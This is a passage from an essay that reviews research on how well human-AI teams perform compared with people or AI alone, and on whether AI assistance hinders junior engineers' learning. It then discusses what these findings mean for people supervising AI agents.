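|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| Together | 69% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. A rough calculation fits this idea. If people and AI make their mistakes independently, exactly one of them is right on about 48% of hotel reviews. To reach their overall accuracy of 69%, people must have chosen the right answer on about 60% of those reviews, compared with 69% if they had always followed the AI. For birds, exactly one is right in 36% of cases. People must have chosen correctly in 86% of those cases, compared with 61% if they had always trusted themselves.

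In decision tasks, where people chose from fixed options, human-AI combinations did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the combinations did 0.19 better. That gain could be due to chance, as only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work divides more naturally, because a person can supply the main idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

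Nearly all of these experiments predate today's models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found much the same pattern. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of the better of the two working alone. The shortfall is based on only 171 results, because most researchers never tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the experiments that fit the overall pattern worst.

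Part of the shortfall may be a statistical effect. Suppose people and AI are equally good, and an experiment measures each with a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations. The higher of the two measurements will then average about 0.11 standard deviations above the true value, so a combination of people and AI that performed exactly as well as either alone would seem to fall short. This matters most where people and AI perform alike, as they did on creation tasks in the new analysis. It can't explain the large losses on tasks where AI is clearly better.

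In the newer experiments, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to support a conclusion. The newer result is also tentative, because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways.

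*AutoAnalysis* also used light supervision. AI agents found the papers, decided which ones qualified and extracted the numbers, while the three researchers set the rules and checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A model from another company rechecked the numbers from 30 papers and found no errors. That is reassuring, but if the agents had made an error in one paper in twenty, a sample of 30 would still contain no errors about a fifth of the time.

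These experiments suggest that supervisors add most when they set a goal and leave the details to the agent, as in the creative tasks. Accepting or rejecting finished work is closer to a decision task, where giving a person the final decision often makes the result worse if the AI is better at the task. A company may still want a person to decide, because that person knows something the agent doesn't or because somebody has to be accountable for the outcome. None of this evidence comes from people supervising agents over several days, so applying it to that situation is a guess.

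### Where future supervisors learn

If people can correct an AI only on tasks they are good at themselves, supervision depends on skills that today's supervisors learned before they had agents. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who do less hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. An Anthropic employee describes a similar problem on days when everything breaks: "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

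*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether AI help gets in the way of learning. In the study, 52 mostly junior software engineers had up to 35 minutes to do two small tasks with Trio, a Python library that helps programs do several things at once. None of them had used it before. A randomly chosen half had a GPT-4o chatbot that could write the complete solution if they asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

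The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but that could easily be chance. Some engineers in that group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the chatbot, which used up much of the time it saved. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Engineers without AI made more mistakes during the tasks, and Shen and Tamkin think those engineers learned by fixing them.

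How the engineers used the chatbot seems to have mattered a great deal. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the engineers with AI into six patterns of use. The 12 in the three low-scoring patterns mostly let the chatbot write or fix the code, and averaged about 33% on the quiz. The other 12 asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions, and averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the engineers without AI. But the engineers chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked more questions may have been more capable or curious and would have scored well anyway.

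Each group had only 26 people, so the true effect of AI on the quiz could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The quiz also came right after the tasks, so it can't show what the engineers remembered a month later. The writer Tom Smykowski objects that the trial measures how people learn an unfamiliar library, not how AI affects programmers in general (InfoQ, 2026). That is a fair limit on the result, though programmers routinely work with unfamiliar tools.

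For supervisors, a bigger limitation is that the quiz tested code reading, finding errors and basic concepts. Those skills help people review an agent's work, but they are only part of what people need to choose a project or design a system. Nobody can test skill at those choices after 35 minutes. Longer studies are also difficult. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot analysis in which students scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than in supervised exams without it. The researchers could not attribute the difference to AI, because assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes.

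Agents might help people learn some kinds of judgement faster. An architect who used to see the consequences of one large design every few years could have agents build three versions and add the same new features to each. A beginner could learn a lot from that, but only by making the design choices and finding out why some failed. Approving an agent's designs without comment, even for years, would probably teach them very little.

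Beginners also need jobs where they can learn, but the well-specified tasks at the bottom of Anthropic's ladder are the ones agents now do best. A company that gives those tasks to agents saves money immediately, while the shortage of experienced supervisors appears years later and affects its competitors too. Training beginners is a risky investment for a company because they can take their skills to another employer.

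AI did not appear to make junior developers less useful at the company that He and colleagues studied. Output rose by about 27% among the most junior group when they adopted AI, and by around 40% among senior developers, a difference that could be due to chance. But the study measured only the output of employed developers, so it can't show how many juniors the company would hire in future.

Employment figures for young workers could show whether companies are hiring fewer beginners, but they are hard to interpret. Many of the jobs in which AI is most useful can also be done from home. If beginners learn less when they rarely sit next to experienced colleagues, employers may prefer people who are already trained, and youth employment in those jobs would fall even without AI. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing jobs that are equally suited to remote work but differ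 in how much of the work AI can do.
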